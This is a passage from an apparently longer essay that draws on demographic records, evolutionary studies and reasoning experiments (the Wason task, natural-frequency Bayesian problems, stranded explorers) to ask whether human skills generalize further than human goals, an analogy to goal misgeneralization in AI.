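The number of children people have today is evidence of how well their evolved drives still promote fitness. Some countries have official registers covering about a century of family records, long enough to check whether having few children leads to more descendants in later generations.

### The fertility decline

Demographers usually report the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have if, at every age, she gave birth at the same rate as women of that age did in a particular year. The replacement rate is about 2.1 where few children die.

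Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory (2026), in *Births*, report 3,606,400 births in the United States in 2025, 1 percent fewer than the year before. The Wall Street Journal calculated a total fertility rate of 1.57 from the same provisional data, according to the newspaper To Vima. South Korea's rate rose by 0.05 to 0.8, about half the US rate, and the average age of mothers was 33.8, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026).

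The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) reports that the worldwide fertility rate fell from 3.31 children per woman in 1990 to 2.25. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) describes a newer paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who conclude that world fertility has now dropped below replacement. They expect the population to peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the UN projects. They don't claim to know the exact year fertility dropped below replacement. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports that the estimates differ by a few hundredths of a child per woman, which can be less than the margin of error.

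The total fertility rate can fall even if nobody has fewer children. When women have their children later each year, some births move out of the present year and into future ones. Roughly:

rate in a given year = children per woman × (1 − yearly rise in mothers' average age)

If every woman has two children, but mothers' average age rises by a tenth of a year every year, the fertility rate is only 1.8. When the average age stops rising, the rate returns to 2 without any change in what people want. Something like this may be happening in South Korea. The Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs (KIHASA) reports research attributing the upturn in 2024 to a growing number of women in their early thirties and, perhaps, to couples catching up on marriages and births postponed during the pandemic. A change over a year or two is therefore poor evidence about human drives, much weaker than the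 decline that has lasted for generations.

### Fewer births before modern contraceptives

Europe's birth rates began to fall long before the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960. In *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) draw on Ansley Coale and Susan Watkins's large 1986 study of European provinces. They date the start of the decline to when an index of overall fertility had fallen by 10 percent. Most of Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand reached this point between 1880 and 1920, and France reached it around 1800.

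Rubber condoms were available by 1880, but many couples relied on withdrawal, abstinence or abortion. In France, the decline in birth rates began before anyone made rubber condoms.

This weakens a common version of the argument from evolution, in which people still follow an old sexual drive but a new device prevents children. Couples who practiced withdrawal or abstained had no such device. They knew that sex led to children, and they gave up some sexual pleasure to avoid having more. They must have wanted other things more than that pleasure, such as a more comfortable life or better prospects for the children they already had.

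If those small families did lower fitness, human motivation still failed to promote it. But the cause was a change in how people weighed several old wants, so condoms are a misleading symbol of the whole decline, though they fit the later part better. Kaplan and colleagues date a second wave to between 1965 and 1985, when fertility fell markedly in most countries of Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, and dropped from already low levels to below replacement in many rich countries. Effective contraception was spreading in those years, and it let couples have sex as often as they liked without the resulting births.

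Part of the first decline in fertility may not have reduced fitness, because more children were surviving. Liu and Lummaa (2013) describe a fall from more than four children per woman to around two. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a quarter of children once died before adulthood, so that four births left three adults. If only 2 percent die, just over three births leave three adults. Better survival would then account for about half of a fall from four births to two.

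Kaplan and colleagues explain the rest as an evolved response to new conditions. Foragers need years to learn to hunt and gather well, so selection favored parents who noticed how much their children would benefit from skill and invested more in each child when the benefit was larger. In an economy where wages depend on education, the same tendency leads parents to spend heavily on a few children. Falling child mortality has the same effect, since a child who is likely to survive will need support for longer.

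In their account, wealth also used to raise fertility through the body. When all wealth was food, a woman who ate better became fertile again sooner after a birth, so a good food supply led to more children without anybody intending it. Money and land have no such effect on ovulation. Part of the lost link between wealth and fertility therefore never depended on people's goals, and attributing the link's whole decline to misfiring motives overstates how much motives changed.

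Kaplan and colleagues also distinguish the fall to two children, which they think parents wanted, from the fall below two. The second happens largely among educated people, who spend years on training and on finding a suitable partner. Many of them then have fewer children than they want because fertility declines with age. Birth control meanwhile prevents most families from having more children than they want, so families that exceed their goal no longer offset those that fall short. If this is right, birth rates are below replacement partly because people don't have all the children they want, though having them would have served fitness better. Those missing births therefore can't be used as evidence of weak goals to support the asymmetry reading.

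### Whether small families could raise fitness

Having fewer children doesn't always mean having fewer descendants. Suppose parents have 12 units of food and can raise six children on 2 units each or three on 4 units each. If 30 percent of the children on 2 units live to have families of their own, compared with 70 percent of those on 4 units, the six yield an average of 1.8 parents in the next generation and the three yield 2.1. If nearly all the children survive either way, the larger family has about twice as many descendants, unless the extra investment in each child helps in some later generation.

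Some researchers suspected that small families eventually have more descendants because their children are educated and wealthy and pass on these advantages. The advantage would have to be very large, since two children produce as many grandchildren as six only if they have, on average, three times as many children each. Jason Collins writes in *Socioeconomic status versus fitness* that the investment must at some point lead to more children.

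In the 1990s, Kaplan and colleagues surveyed men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, to test whether those with moderate-sized families had the most grandchildren, and found that they didn't. Children from smaller families got more education and earned more, but they didn't have enough children to make up for the smaller size of the families they came from. Kaplan and colleagues take this as evidence that modern fertility doesn't maximize fitness. But the study followed descendants for only a short time, and its sample may not have been representative.

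A Swedish study, *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012), avoided both. It began with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. The researchers knew each person's childhood family size and the occupation of the head of the household. They used national registers to trace these people's descendants to the end of 2009, when the grandchildren's generation was complete and the great-grandchildren's had begun.

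They measured social success by school marks, university entry and family income, and reproductive success by survival to age 16, marriage before 40 and number of children. Because the generations overlapped, they also combined all living descendants in a single estimate:

estimated fitness = sum over living descendants of (relatedness × expected future children)

Relatedness is one half for a child and one quarter for a grandchild. A granddaughter who could expect 1.6 more children, given her age and the number she already had, would add 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4 to a grandparent's total. The table gives some of the results in standard deviations, adjusted for factors such as birthweight and the mother's age. A positive figure means people with the stated background did better than the comparison group.

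| Outcome for the person born 1915–1929 | Grew up with 1–2 children in the family, compared with 7 or more | Parents in higher white-collar work, compared with unskilled manual work |
|---|---|---|
| School marks | +0.33 | +0.41 |
| University entry | +0.96 | +1.41 |
| Family income | +0.21 | +0.77 |
| Number of children | −0.05 | +0.16 |
| Estimated long-term fitness | −0.12 | +0.10 |

People from small families did better at school and earned more, but they had no more children than people from very large ones, and their long-term fitness was slightly lower. By having fewer children, their parents had therefore made those children more socially successful, but no later gain in reproduction made up for the smaller family.

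Goodman and colleagues found the same result when they looked at the families these people had themselves. Among both rich and poor, each additional child was associated with more grandchildren and higher estimated fitness, right up to the largest families. These people had 1.7 children on average, far below the number that would have maximized their fitness.

The advantages faded as they passed down the generations. The class of the original parents explained an extra 11.2 percent of the variation in their children's education, 3.2 percent in their grandchildren's and 1.6 percent in their great-grandchildren's. The size of the original family explained an extra 2.0, 1.1 and 0.3 percent. Advantages that shrink this quickly are unlikely to produce a great many descendants, even after more than a century.

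A better objection is that high status might help a family line only during disasters. If wealthy families survive famines and wars much better than others, having two rich children could leave more descendants over many centuries than having a larger, poorer family, and Swedish records from 1915 to 2009 can't rule this out. But parents would be having fewer children in every generation for a benefit that might never come, and the Swedish state now protects poor families from famine too.

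The study also compares different families, and those with many children differ in other ways. Parents who love large families may pass this love on, so their children would have more children themselves, which could hide real harm from growing up with many siblings. *The Biocultural Origins of Human Capital Formation*, by Galor and Klemp, reduces this problem with records of nearly half a million people in Quebec from the 16th to the 18th century. It uses the partly random delay between a couple's wedding and their first birth, which affects how many children they have without reflecting how many they want. More fecund couples had more children, but moderately fecund couples had more descendants in the long run. So the trade-off can exist, and researchers can detect it in genealogical records. The difference between old Quebec and modern Sweden is what one would expect if investing in children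 stopped increasing the number of descendants once nearly all children survived.

Evolutionary researchers have largely stopped arguing that having a small family is a hidden reproductive strategy. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* notes that even human behavioral ecologists, who usually look for the reproductive benefit of a behavior, are changing their stance because low fertility clearly doesn't maximize fitness. Goodman and colleagues favor explanations in which evolved decision-making goes wrong in a new environment.

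### Status, mating and income

Research on status suggests that people can still turn their efforts into what they want, such as food, sex or status, though its findings have changed over time. If they couldn't, that alone might explain low fertility.

As Liu and Lummaa recount, Daniel Vining challenged evolutionary accounts of human behavior in 1986 by pointing out that high-status families in modern societies didn't use their greater resources to have more children, as such families do in many small-scale societies. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* cites many studies in which people with more food, property or standing have more children, especially if they are men, but adds that this pattern is far from universal.

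Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, studied the link between status and reproduction in a representative sample of men in Quebec. Status did not correlate with how many children the men had. Pérusse then estimated how many children each man could be expected to father, given how often he had sex. Status accounted for as much as 62 percent of the variance in this potential fertility, a correlation of about 0.79. Pérusse concluded that high-status men would have had substantially more children if not for contraception and monogamy.

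In terms of attainment and coupling, Pérusse's successful men still got what status had brought men in many earlier societies, but it no longer led to children, as the asymmetry reading predicts. They show no sign of the low attainment that failed skills would produce. Rising wealth can't explain the pattern either, because more options should have increased both their mating and their number of children if the two were still coupled.

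The evidence is weaker than the 62 percent figure suggests. It is the highest figure Pérusse found, and the number of children a man could expect to father is itself an estimate. More importantly, his subjects had grown up in Quebec, so they may have succeeded because learning repaired the failure, which is consistent with the shared-failure reading.

The link between status and number of children also seems to have disappeared less completely than Vining thought. In Goodman and colleagues' Swedish data, people from higher-class families had somewhat more children, mainly because men from the lower classes were more often childless. Martin Kolk later used Swedish registers to add up people's incomes over most of their working lives. Men with higher lifetime incomes had more children in every group of birth years he studied. Women with higher lifetime incomes had fewer children in the earlier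 generations but more in the later ones.

Income and children can influence each other, which makes such results hard to interpret. Men may work more once they become fathers, or employers may promote them, and a man's lifetime income includes any increase that fatherhood caused. *Trends in Childlessness Among Highly Educated Men in Sweden* limits this problem by measuring income five years after a man's graduation, around the time he would be looking for a partner or preparing to have children.

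Other countries show a similar difference between the sexes. In *Salaries, degrees, and babies*, a study of Japanese people born between 1943 and 1975, men with university degrees were more likely than other men to have children in all but the oldest group. Women with degrees were less likely to have children if they were born between 1956 and 1970, but the difference was not statistically significant in the youngest group. Using American data, Stulp, Sear and colleagues (2016) found in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II* that higher income tended to go with fewer births for women, while greater net worth more often went with more births.

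A man's income can thus still raise his chances of having children, even in a country where nearly everyone has a small family. This is consistent with the decline, because comparing people at one time shows whether successful people have more children than others but leaves out any change that affects everyone. If the whole population goes from five children to two, the richest can still have slightly more than the rest. These comparisons also don't measure coupling directly, since coupling in the model concerns one person's options, and rich people differ from poor people in far more than their choices.

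Stulp and Barrett (2016), in *Wealth, fertility and adaptive behaviour in industrial populations*, warn against treating the weak link between wealth and fertility as simple proof that modern behavior is maladaptive. They stress that people decide about children under economic and social pressures, including insecurity. Some of the apparent weakness of the link in the records will therefore result from a shortage of good options.

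The evidence still supports a moderate version of the claim that capabilities generalize further than goals in modern adults. They are good at getting many of the things their drives reward, but these things now add less to fitness than they did in many earlier societies. Children are the main exception to this success, since many people have fewer than they hoped for.

### Whether selection is changing the drives

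Selection still acts in modern populations, and researchers can reasonably measure it by the number of children people have. In Goodman and colleagues' study, the number of children correlated at 0.84 with estimated long-term fitness, and the number of grandchildren at 0.97. The number of great-grandchildren was less reliable because not all of them had been born yet. People from working-class families seemed to have more of them only because their descendants had children younger.

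Goodman and colleagues report that earlier studies consistently found selection for having a first child at a younger age, in both traditional and modern populations. One American study also found selection for shorter height, lower cholesterol and lower blood pressure in women. None of these traits is a drive, although an early first birth could reflect one.

For a trait that depends on many genes, a standard formula gives the expected change:

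change per generation = heritability × selection differential

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait among people that comes from inherited genetic differences. The selection differential is the difference in that trait between the average parent, counting each parent once per child, and the average person. If parents counted this way want 0.3 more children than the average person does, and heritability is 0.2, the next generation will want 0.06 (0.3 × 0.2) more children on average. At that rate, going from the American fertility rate of 1.57 to 2.1 would take about nine generations, or some 270 years if a generation lasts 30 years. The 0.3 and 0.2 are invented, and the estimate also assumes that people have as many children as they want and that conditions stay the same.

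Researchers use genetic data to look for such changes directly. They first compare the DNA of large numbers of people to find variants that are slightly more common among those with, for example, more years of schooling. They then add up the variants each person carries, weighting each by its estimated effect, to get a polygenic score. A score predicts a trait only loosely, but researchers can check whether people with high scores have more or fewer children.

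Jonathan Beauchamp's 2016 study of older Americans of European ancestry found that people with higher genetic scores for education had fewer children. This implied a decline of a small fraction of a year of schooling per generation, while actual schooling had risen by years over the 20th century. Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017) found the same relation in Iceland, where people with high scores had fewer children and had them later. This held even when the researchers accounted for how much education people actually had. The average score in Iceland fell slowly over most of the 20th century.

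These findings could mean that selection is starting to bring people's drives closer to fitness, or that it is acting on abilities, health or personality and leaving drives unchanged. The first reading fits Kaplan's account, in which an old tendency to invest in skills leads to small families. If people now pursue education at the expense of having children, selection against an inherited inclination toward it brings behavior closer to fitness. But the score isn't a direct measure of the desire for status or education, because it also reflects those other traits.

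Iain Mathieson and colleagues (2023) looked for genetic variants associated with the number of children people have or with having none, rather than with education. They found several dozen places in the genome, many of which affect the reproductive system, including the timing of puberty, sex hormones, endometriosis and the age of menopause. Variants like these can help people have the children they want, which would be a gain in attainment in the model's terms. The findings give little sign that selection has so far strengthened the wish for children.

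Family background can bias all these results. Parents raise their children as well as passing on their genes, so a variant that leads parents to value schooling may affect a child's life even if the child doesn't inherit it. Variants also differ in frequency between regions and social groups with different customs about family size. Researchers adjust for ancestry, but no adjustment removes these problems entirely. Most of the data also come from people of European descent.

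Another problem is that Beauchamp's subjects mostly had children in the mid-20th century, when education and fertility were related differently than they are among later-born women in Swedish and Japanese registers. If educated women now have as many children as other women, selection against variants associated with education may be weakening or may have stopped.

### Whether large families will reverse the decline

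Even without a new drive, fertility could recover if children from large families tend to have large families themselves. Suppose a tenth of the population has four children per woman, everyone else has 1.5, and all children grow up to have families at their parents' rate. The high-fertility group grows to 23 percent of the population after one generation, 44 percent after two and 68 percent after three. The average rises from 1.75 children to 3.2, although neither group has changed its behavior.

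Collins and Lionel Page put this kind of mechanism into population forecasts in 2019. The UN assumed that fertility in countries that had completed the decline would settle around a long-term level. In Collins and Page's model, people inherited part of their parents' tendency to have many children, so fertility rose over time and world population ended up larger than the UN expected. The UN's own forecasts have since moved in the opposite direction. Its 2024 revision gives an 80 percent chance that world population will peak this century, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier, according to its summary of results.

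In 2014 Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist built a model in which people acquire lifestyles from their parents and from the rest of society. Similarity between parents and children raised fertility over time in this model too. But fertility could stay low indefinitely if new low-fertility lifestyles kept appearing and spread quickly enough. Their argument therefore supports a recovery in fertility only if modern societies stop inventing attractive alternatives to large families.

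Samuel Arenberg and colleagues (2022) denied that inheritance, whether genetic or cultural, is enough by itself to make the population grow in the long run. Their objection is easy to see in the example above if some children leave the high-fertility group. The group can keep growing from its own children only if

children per woman × share who keep the pattern > about 2.1

If women in a group have four children each on average and 60 percent of those children stay, 2.4 children per woman remain in the group and it grows. If the average falls to three, only 1.8 remain and the group shrinks, even though its women still have twice as many children as other women. In both cases, children of large families are more likely than others to have large families, but in the second this only slows the decline.

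Who is right depends on how closely children match their parents' family size and how long high-fertility groups keep having many children. The Swedish records offer little support for strong inheritance. People who grew up with at least six siblings had only 0.05 standard deviations more children than those with one sibling or none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they were born between 1915 and 1929, when large families were much more common. In a population where most couples have one or two children, those who choose to have five may differ more from their neighbors, and may pass more of that difference on to their children.

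A recovery through large families wouldn't show that selection had repaired human drives. Children may learn to value a big family from their parents or religious community, and their grandchildren may lose that value by moving to a city. Such a change would fit the retraining reading at least as well. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing whether adopted people's family sizes follow those of the parents who raised them or those of their biological parents.

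## Tests of human skills in unfamiliar conditions

The adults in the birth records are good at getting much of what they want, but most of them grew up in the conditions where they succeed. The shared-failure reading is about people's first contact with unfamiliar conditions. Psychologists can come close to observing that by giving people a problem they have never seen and recording their first answer.

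### Checking a rule

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason introduced a puzzle called the selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 2 and 7. The player has to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

The right answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The K can't break it because the rule concerns only vowels, and the 2 can't break it because the rule also allows even numbers behind consonants. In results that Wason published with Philip Johnson-Laird in 1970, only 4 percent of people chose A and 7, while 46 percent chose A and 2, and 33 percent chose A alone.

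People do much better when the rule concerns a benefit that someone has to earn. Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, argued that selection gave humans specialized procedures for detecting cheats, because cooperation for mutual benefit can't evolve among individuals who fail to notice when others take without giving anything in return. She tested this on Harvard undergraduates, 24 in each experiment, using rules they could never have met before. One rule was that any man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. For some students, a story presented cassava as a rationed benefit that required a tattoo. For others, the same rule only described an imaginary people, and the story suggested that tattooed men might live where cassava was available.

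| Kind of rule | Logically correct, first experiment | Logically correct, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, about earning a benefit | 75% | 71% |
| Familiar, about travel | 46% | 38% |
| Abstract, about letters and numbers | 25% | 29% |
| Unfamiliar, purely descriptive | 21% | 25% |

These figures could mean that stories about benefits help people think logically. To test this, Cosmides reversed the rule, so that any man with a tattoo eats cassava root. The logical answer was now to check the tattooed men and the men who weren't eating cassava, but a student looking for cheats would still check the men who were eating it and the men without tattoos. In two experiments with the reversed rule, 67 and 75 percent of students picked the cards that would expose a cheat, and only one student out of 48 gave the logical answer.

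This is roughly what the shared-failure reading predicts for an evolved skill. Students did well on problems that resembled one their ancestors faced, and when logic and cheat-catching gave different answers, they made the mistake a cheat-catcher would make. But the skill also carried over to an unfamiliar case. About three-quarters of the students caught the cheats at the first attempt, though they knew nothing about the cassava rule. On Cosmides's account, the skill works on any material with the right structure, however unfamiliar. A taste for sugar carries over to ice cream in much the same way.

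### Disputes about the selection task

The failure on abstract rules is well established, but its explanation isn't. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people learn general rules about permission from years of experience with parents, schools and officials. In one of their experiments, 61 percent answered correctly when the rule said only that anyone taking action A must first satisfy precondition P, compared with 19 percent for a rule about letters and numbers. Cosmides replied that only the permission problem restated its rule in plainer words. She also acknowledged that her experiments didn't test how the ability develops. If Cheng and Holyoak are right, the results fit the retraining reading, because students would be good at problems their upbringing had trained them to solve.

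Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that the usual wrong answer, picking A and 2, reflects a sensible way of gathering evidence in ordinary life. Suppose 20 of a village's 1,000 people have eaten a certain berry and 30 have a rash. To find out whether the berry causes the rash, it makes sense to question the people who ate it and the people with the rash. Questioning the 970 without a rash would mostly waste time, because hardly any of them ate the berry. Players who pick A and 2 follow the same policy with only four cards, where it no longer works. If Oaksford and Chater are right, the mistake comes from applying a good habit in a situation it doesn't suit, though either selection or upbringing could have produced the habit.

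Another objection, made in *Does the selection task detect cheater-detection?*, is that researchers relied almost entirely on this one puzzle and so haven't yet tested the cheat-catching hypothesis at all.

*The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) pooled hundreds of experiments and found that people don't choose each card independently of the others, which rules out theories that assume they do. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) summarizes the full analysis of 228 experiments, which supports a two-process account in which intuition picks the cards that match the rule and deliberation looks for cards that could break it. On this account, a story about cheats could help just by bringing rule-breakers to mind, without a special evolved procedure. The analysis also found a simple form of repair, in which people who got feedback over repeated trials switched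 from matching cards to possible counterexamples.

This account has critics too. In an abstract that *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020) reproduces, Kellen and Klauer object that the proposed model often fails to fit the data and is non-identifiable, meaning that different settings of the model give the same predictions, so no amount of data could show which settings are correct. For the comparison with drives, the selection task shows that people often get a simple inference wrong at first and can correct it, but it is much weaker evidence that natural selection caused the mistake.

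### Percentages and counts

Doctors face a less artificial problem when a screening test comes back positive. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) gives an example. Of women aged 40 who go for routine screening, 1 percent have breast cancer. The probability of a positive mammogram is 80 percent for a woman who has breast cancer and 9.6 percent for a woman who doesn't. The problem is to work out how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer.

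Bayes' theorem, the updating rule that Pope applied to odds, gives:

P(cancer, given a positive result) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 = 0.078

The answer is about 8 percent. In an earlier study by David Eddy, 95 out of 100 physicians estimated it to be between 70 and 80 percent.

The problem is easier when it is stated in counts of people, which researchers call natural frequencies. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is the same 7.8 percent.

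Gigerenzer and Hoffrage attribute the difference to evolution. People and other animals learned about the world by observing cases one at a time, while percentages became common only in the 19th century. A mind might therefore have a good method for drawing such conclusions and still fail when the information comes in a form the method can't use. They compare this to feeding a machine Roman numerals to test whether it can multiply.

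To test the idea, they gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 such problems, each in one version with percentages and one with counts. An answer counted only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a valid method. With percentages, students succeeded 16 percent of the time, or 28 percent when the problem required fewer steps. With counts, they succeeded 46 percent of the time, or 50 percent with fewer steps. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) reported that physicians also reached 46 percent with counts.

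Later results were less impressive. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, set out to reconcile twenty years of research. Their full analysis, published the next year, found average success rates of 4 percent with percentages and 24 percent with counts, according to Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*. Counts clearly help, but about three-quarters of people fail even with this supposedly natural format. A defender of the evolutionary account can point out that a printed summary of 1,000 cases is also new to the species, since nobody in the ancestral environment was given counts of sick and healthy people in a single sentence.

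A simpler explanation is that counts make the arithmetic easier. The version with percentages requires multiplying fractions, adding the products and dividing, while the version with counts requires only one addition and one division. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage derive this themselves, and the simpler arithmetic would help any reasoner, whatever its history. Counts also make it obvious that the eight women with cancer are part of the group of 103, which is the core of the nested-sets account.

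Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer compared the two explanations in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?* by looking at differences between people. If selection made counts easy to process automatically, counts should help people about equally, however analytically they think. If people have to work out which group contains which, as the nested-sets account holds, analytical thinkers should gain more. The researchers found that differences in how people process information predict success, which fits the nested-sets account better.

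Weber and colleagues studied the errors people make when they are given counts. Many converted the counts back into percentages and then went wrong in the harder calculation. They had years of schooling in percentages, and this training led them away from the easier method. Errors on a new problem can therefore come from a person's own past as well as from the evolutionary past of the species.

Rewriting the question improved the doctors' answers by suiting the problem to the way people think, without making the doctors better at calculating. The skill that lets someone judge a patient's risk well from a leaflet printed in counts would still fail in the old format.

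### Explorers among people who thrived

People may reason much better when their lives depend on it than when they solve puzzles on paper. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) therefore consider European explorers stranded in places where local people lived well. These cases test the general ability to work things out, which, on the asymmetry reading, carried humans into new environments. They don't test a move from ancestral to modern conditions, since foraging in a desert is closer to ancestral life than living in London was.

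Henrich and McElreath's *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* describes Robert Burke's attempt in 1860 to be the first European to cross Australia from south to north. Burke and three companions left their base camp at Cooper's Creek with camels, a horse and food for 12 weeks. They reached the northern coast in eight weeks, but the journey back took longer. Their supplies ran short, they ate their pack animals, and one man, Gray, died. When the others got back, the support crew had recently left. They tried and failed to trap birds and rats. As they walked beside a creek, they accepted gifts of fish from Aboriginal people but couldn't work out how to catch fish themselves.

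Burke and Wills's party copied one local food, a bread made from the spores of nardoo, an aquatic fern, but they had seen only part of the process. Nardoo is toxic and hard to digest without proper preparation, and Burke and Wills grew weaker on what seemed to be plenty of food until they died. The last man, King, survived because a local group, the Yantruwanta, took him in.

The men didn't know how to prepare nardoo properly, and their appetite didn't warn them that it wasn't nourishing them. In one of his last journal entries, Wills wrote that as far as appetite was concerned, it gave the greatest satisfaction. His hunger responded to a full stomach, which usually means nourishment but here didn't. The Yantruwanta had the same hunger, but their way of preparing the spores made nardoo worth eating. By working out how to prepare it, their ancestors had restored the link between hunger and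 survival without changing the hunger itself.

Sir John Franklin's 1845 expedition had two ships, an extensive library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships off King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and all 129 men died, mostly from starvation and scurvy. Yet Boyd writes in *Culture* that Inuit had been raising children in the region for at least 700 years. They wore layered caribou clothing with waterproof seams, heated snow houses with seal-fat lamps, and harpooned seals at breathing holes in the ice. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He asked the local Netsilik to teach him, and his whole crew survived.

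Boyd and colleagues use these cases to argue against a view they attribute to Tooby, Cosmides and Steven Pinker, that humans spread across the world because individuals can reason about cause and effect and improvise solutions. Franklin's men had the same brains as the Netsilik and about two years to work out how to survive in the Arctic. Boyd and colleagues conclude that no individual is clever enough to work this out, and that people manage to live there because they inherit the tested discoveries of many generations. Pope's description of culture as training data fits this conclusion well.

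### The selection problem in the explorer cases

These expeditions are a biased sample. Writers remember Burke and Franklin because they failed so badly, and are less likely to write about a party that adapted and came home on time. Alexander Selkirk, the sailor who partly inspired *Robinson Crusoe*, survived alone for more than four years on an island off Chile, though he had a mild climate and plenty of goats. The failed expeditions show that intelligent people can fail completely, but we can't tell how often they do without a count of all stranded parties, including the ones that coped.

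The locals are also a selected group. Explorers met only the descendants of people who had learned to survive in a place, because foragers who had arrived there and starved left no community to meet. A first attempt therefore looks unusually poor when compared with the survivors of many attempts.

Franklin's and Amundsen's expeditions also differed in health and size. Franklin's crew was sick, perhaps with lead poisoning from tinned food as well as scurvy, and even expert hunters might have struggled to feed more than 100 men from one stretch of coast. Amundsen had six companions and had planned to spend time in the Arctic. His success shows the value of local teachers, but a small, healthy party would probably have done better than Franklin's even without them.

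A case from Greenland avoids some of these problems because the people were living in their home region. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Polar Inuit, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The group lost its kayaks, fishing spears, and bows and arrows. The survivors remembered these tools but didn't know how to make them. For about 40 years they couldn't hunt caribou, and they caught few of the fish that filled the local streams. In about 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their population grew.

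The Polar Inuit were a small group, and their case is described as the best documented of its kind, so it isn't a random sample. But it shows that strong motives, familiar surroundings and even a memory of the solution may not be enough for people to recover a lost skill within a lifetime. The group survived without the tools, so many of their other skills still worked.

### Children and apes

If individuals are worse at improvising than the Moon landing suggests, humans may have managed in new conditions mainly because they can learn from each other. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared 105 two-year-old children with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. They tested physical skills, such as tracking a hidden reward, judging quantities and choosing a tool, and social skills, such as following a gaze or copying a solution.

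On the physical tests, children and chimpanzees both got about 68 percent right, and orangutans 59 percent. On the social tests, children got about 74 percent right, and both kinds of ape got roughly half that. So before school, and with only a little language, children reasoned about objects no better than chimpanzees, but they were far better at using other people as a source of information.

One weakness of the comparison is that humans ran the social tests, and a chimpanzee might learn more readily from another chimpanzee. Two-year-olds are also still developing, so the result can't show that adult humans reason about objects no better than adult apes. It does suggest that much of the adult human advantage comes from what social learning adds later.

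Boyd and colleagues describe experiments that show how closely children copy adults. An adult opens a puzzle box to get a reward and includes some steps that plainly do nothing. Chimpanzees mostly skip the useless steps, but children copy all of them, which makes them less efficient in the experiment. But when people learn to prepare nardoo, the important steps don't look important, so copying every step could keep them from being poisoned.

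### Reading and arithmetic

Among cases of an old ability put to a new use, reading best supports the view that capabilities generalize further than goals. Writing is only about 5,400 years old, far too recent for selection to have built a brain system for it. Yet Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen showed in 2007 that skilled readers of very different scripts all use nearly the same small area of the left visual cortex. They proposed that reading takes over circuits that evolved to recognize objects, and called this neuronal recycling. Arithmetic similarly draws on a region of the parietal cortex that handles rough quantities, and monkeys have cells in a comparable region that respond to number.

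The old circuits retain biases from their earlier use. An animal needs to recognize a predator from either side, so the visual system tends to treat mirror images as the same thing. Children learning to write often reverse letters and confuse b with d. These errors lean toward what was right in ancestral conditions, as the shared-failure reading predicts. Most children correct them with practice.

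Reading fails the ordinary standard of generalization, since nobody can read a script on first seeing it. It easily meets the more generous standard that Shah and colleagues apply to capabilities, which allows some tuning. According to Dehaene and Cohen's theory, scripts had to suit the visual system to survive, so over centuries scribes kept the shapes that people find easy to recognize. Readers today therefore succeed partly because their brains are flexible and partly because earlier writers adapted scripts to the brain.

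### Improvement without understanding

The asymmetry reading usually treats technology as evidence of how well people reason. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested that assumption in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a sloping track. It had four spokes, each with a weight that participants could slide toward the rim or the hub, and the aim was to make the wheel as fast as possible. For a balanced wheel that rolls without slipping, the acceleration is:

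*a* = *g* × sin(*θ*) / (1 + *I* / (*m* × *R*²))

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *θ* is the angle of the slope, *m* is the wheel's mass and *R* is its radius. *I* is the moment of inertia, which is larger when the mass is farther from the hub. A wheel with all its mass at the rim would accelerate half as fast as one with all its mass at the hub. An unbalanced wheel can also gain speed at the start if one weight is placed where it helps the wheel tip forward. A good design therefore has to combine a low moment of inertia with this initial gain in speed.

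Participants worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts and could see the previous person's last two wheels and how fast they rolled. The wheels got faster along the chain, but participants' understanding of what made them faster did not improve. When the researchers showed them pairs of wheels and asked which would roll faster, people late in the chain did no better than people at the start.

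In other chains, participants could also pass on a written theory, but this didn't lead to faster wheels. A person who received a theory about one effect tended to explore that effect and overlook the other.

Boyd and colleagues find the same process outside the laboratory. When guns reached West Greenland, hunters couldn't use them from kayaks because the kayaks veered off course as soon as the hunters stopped paddling. In 1824 a hunter named Jens Reimer fastened a board to his stern to imitate the rudders on European ships. It worked badly, but younger men copied him. They hid their crude versions under the waterline out of embarrassment, and the boards turned out to keep the kayak steady there. Small improvements over the next 50 years produced the board's modern form.

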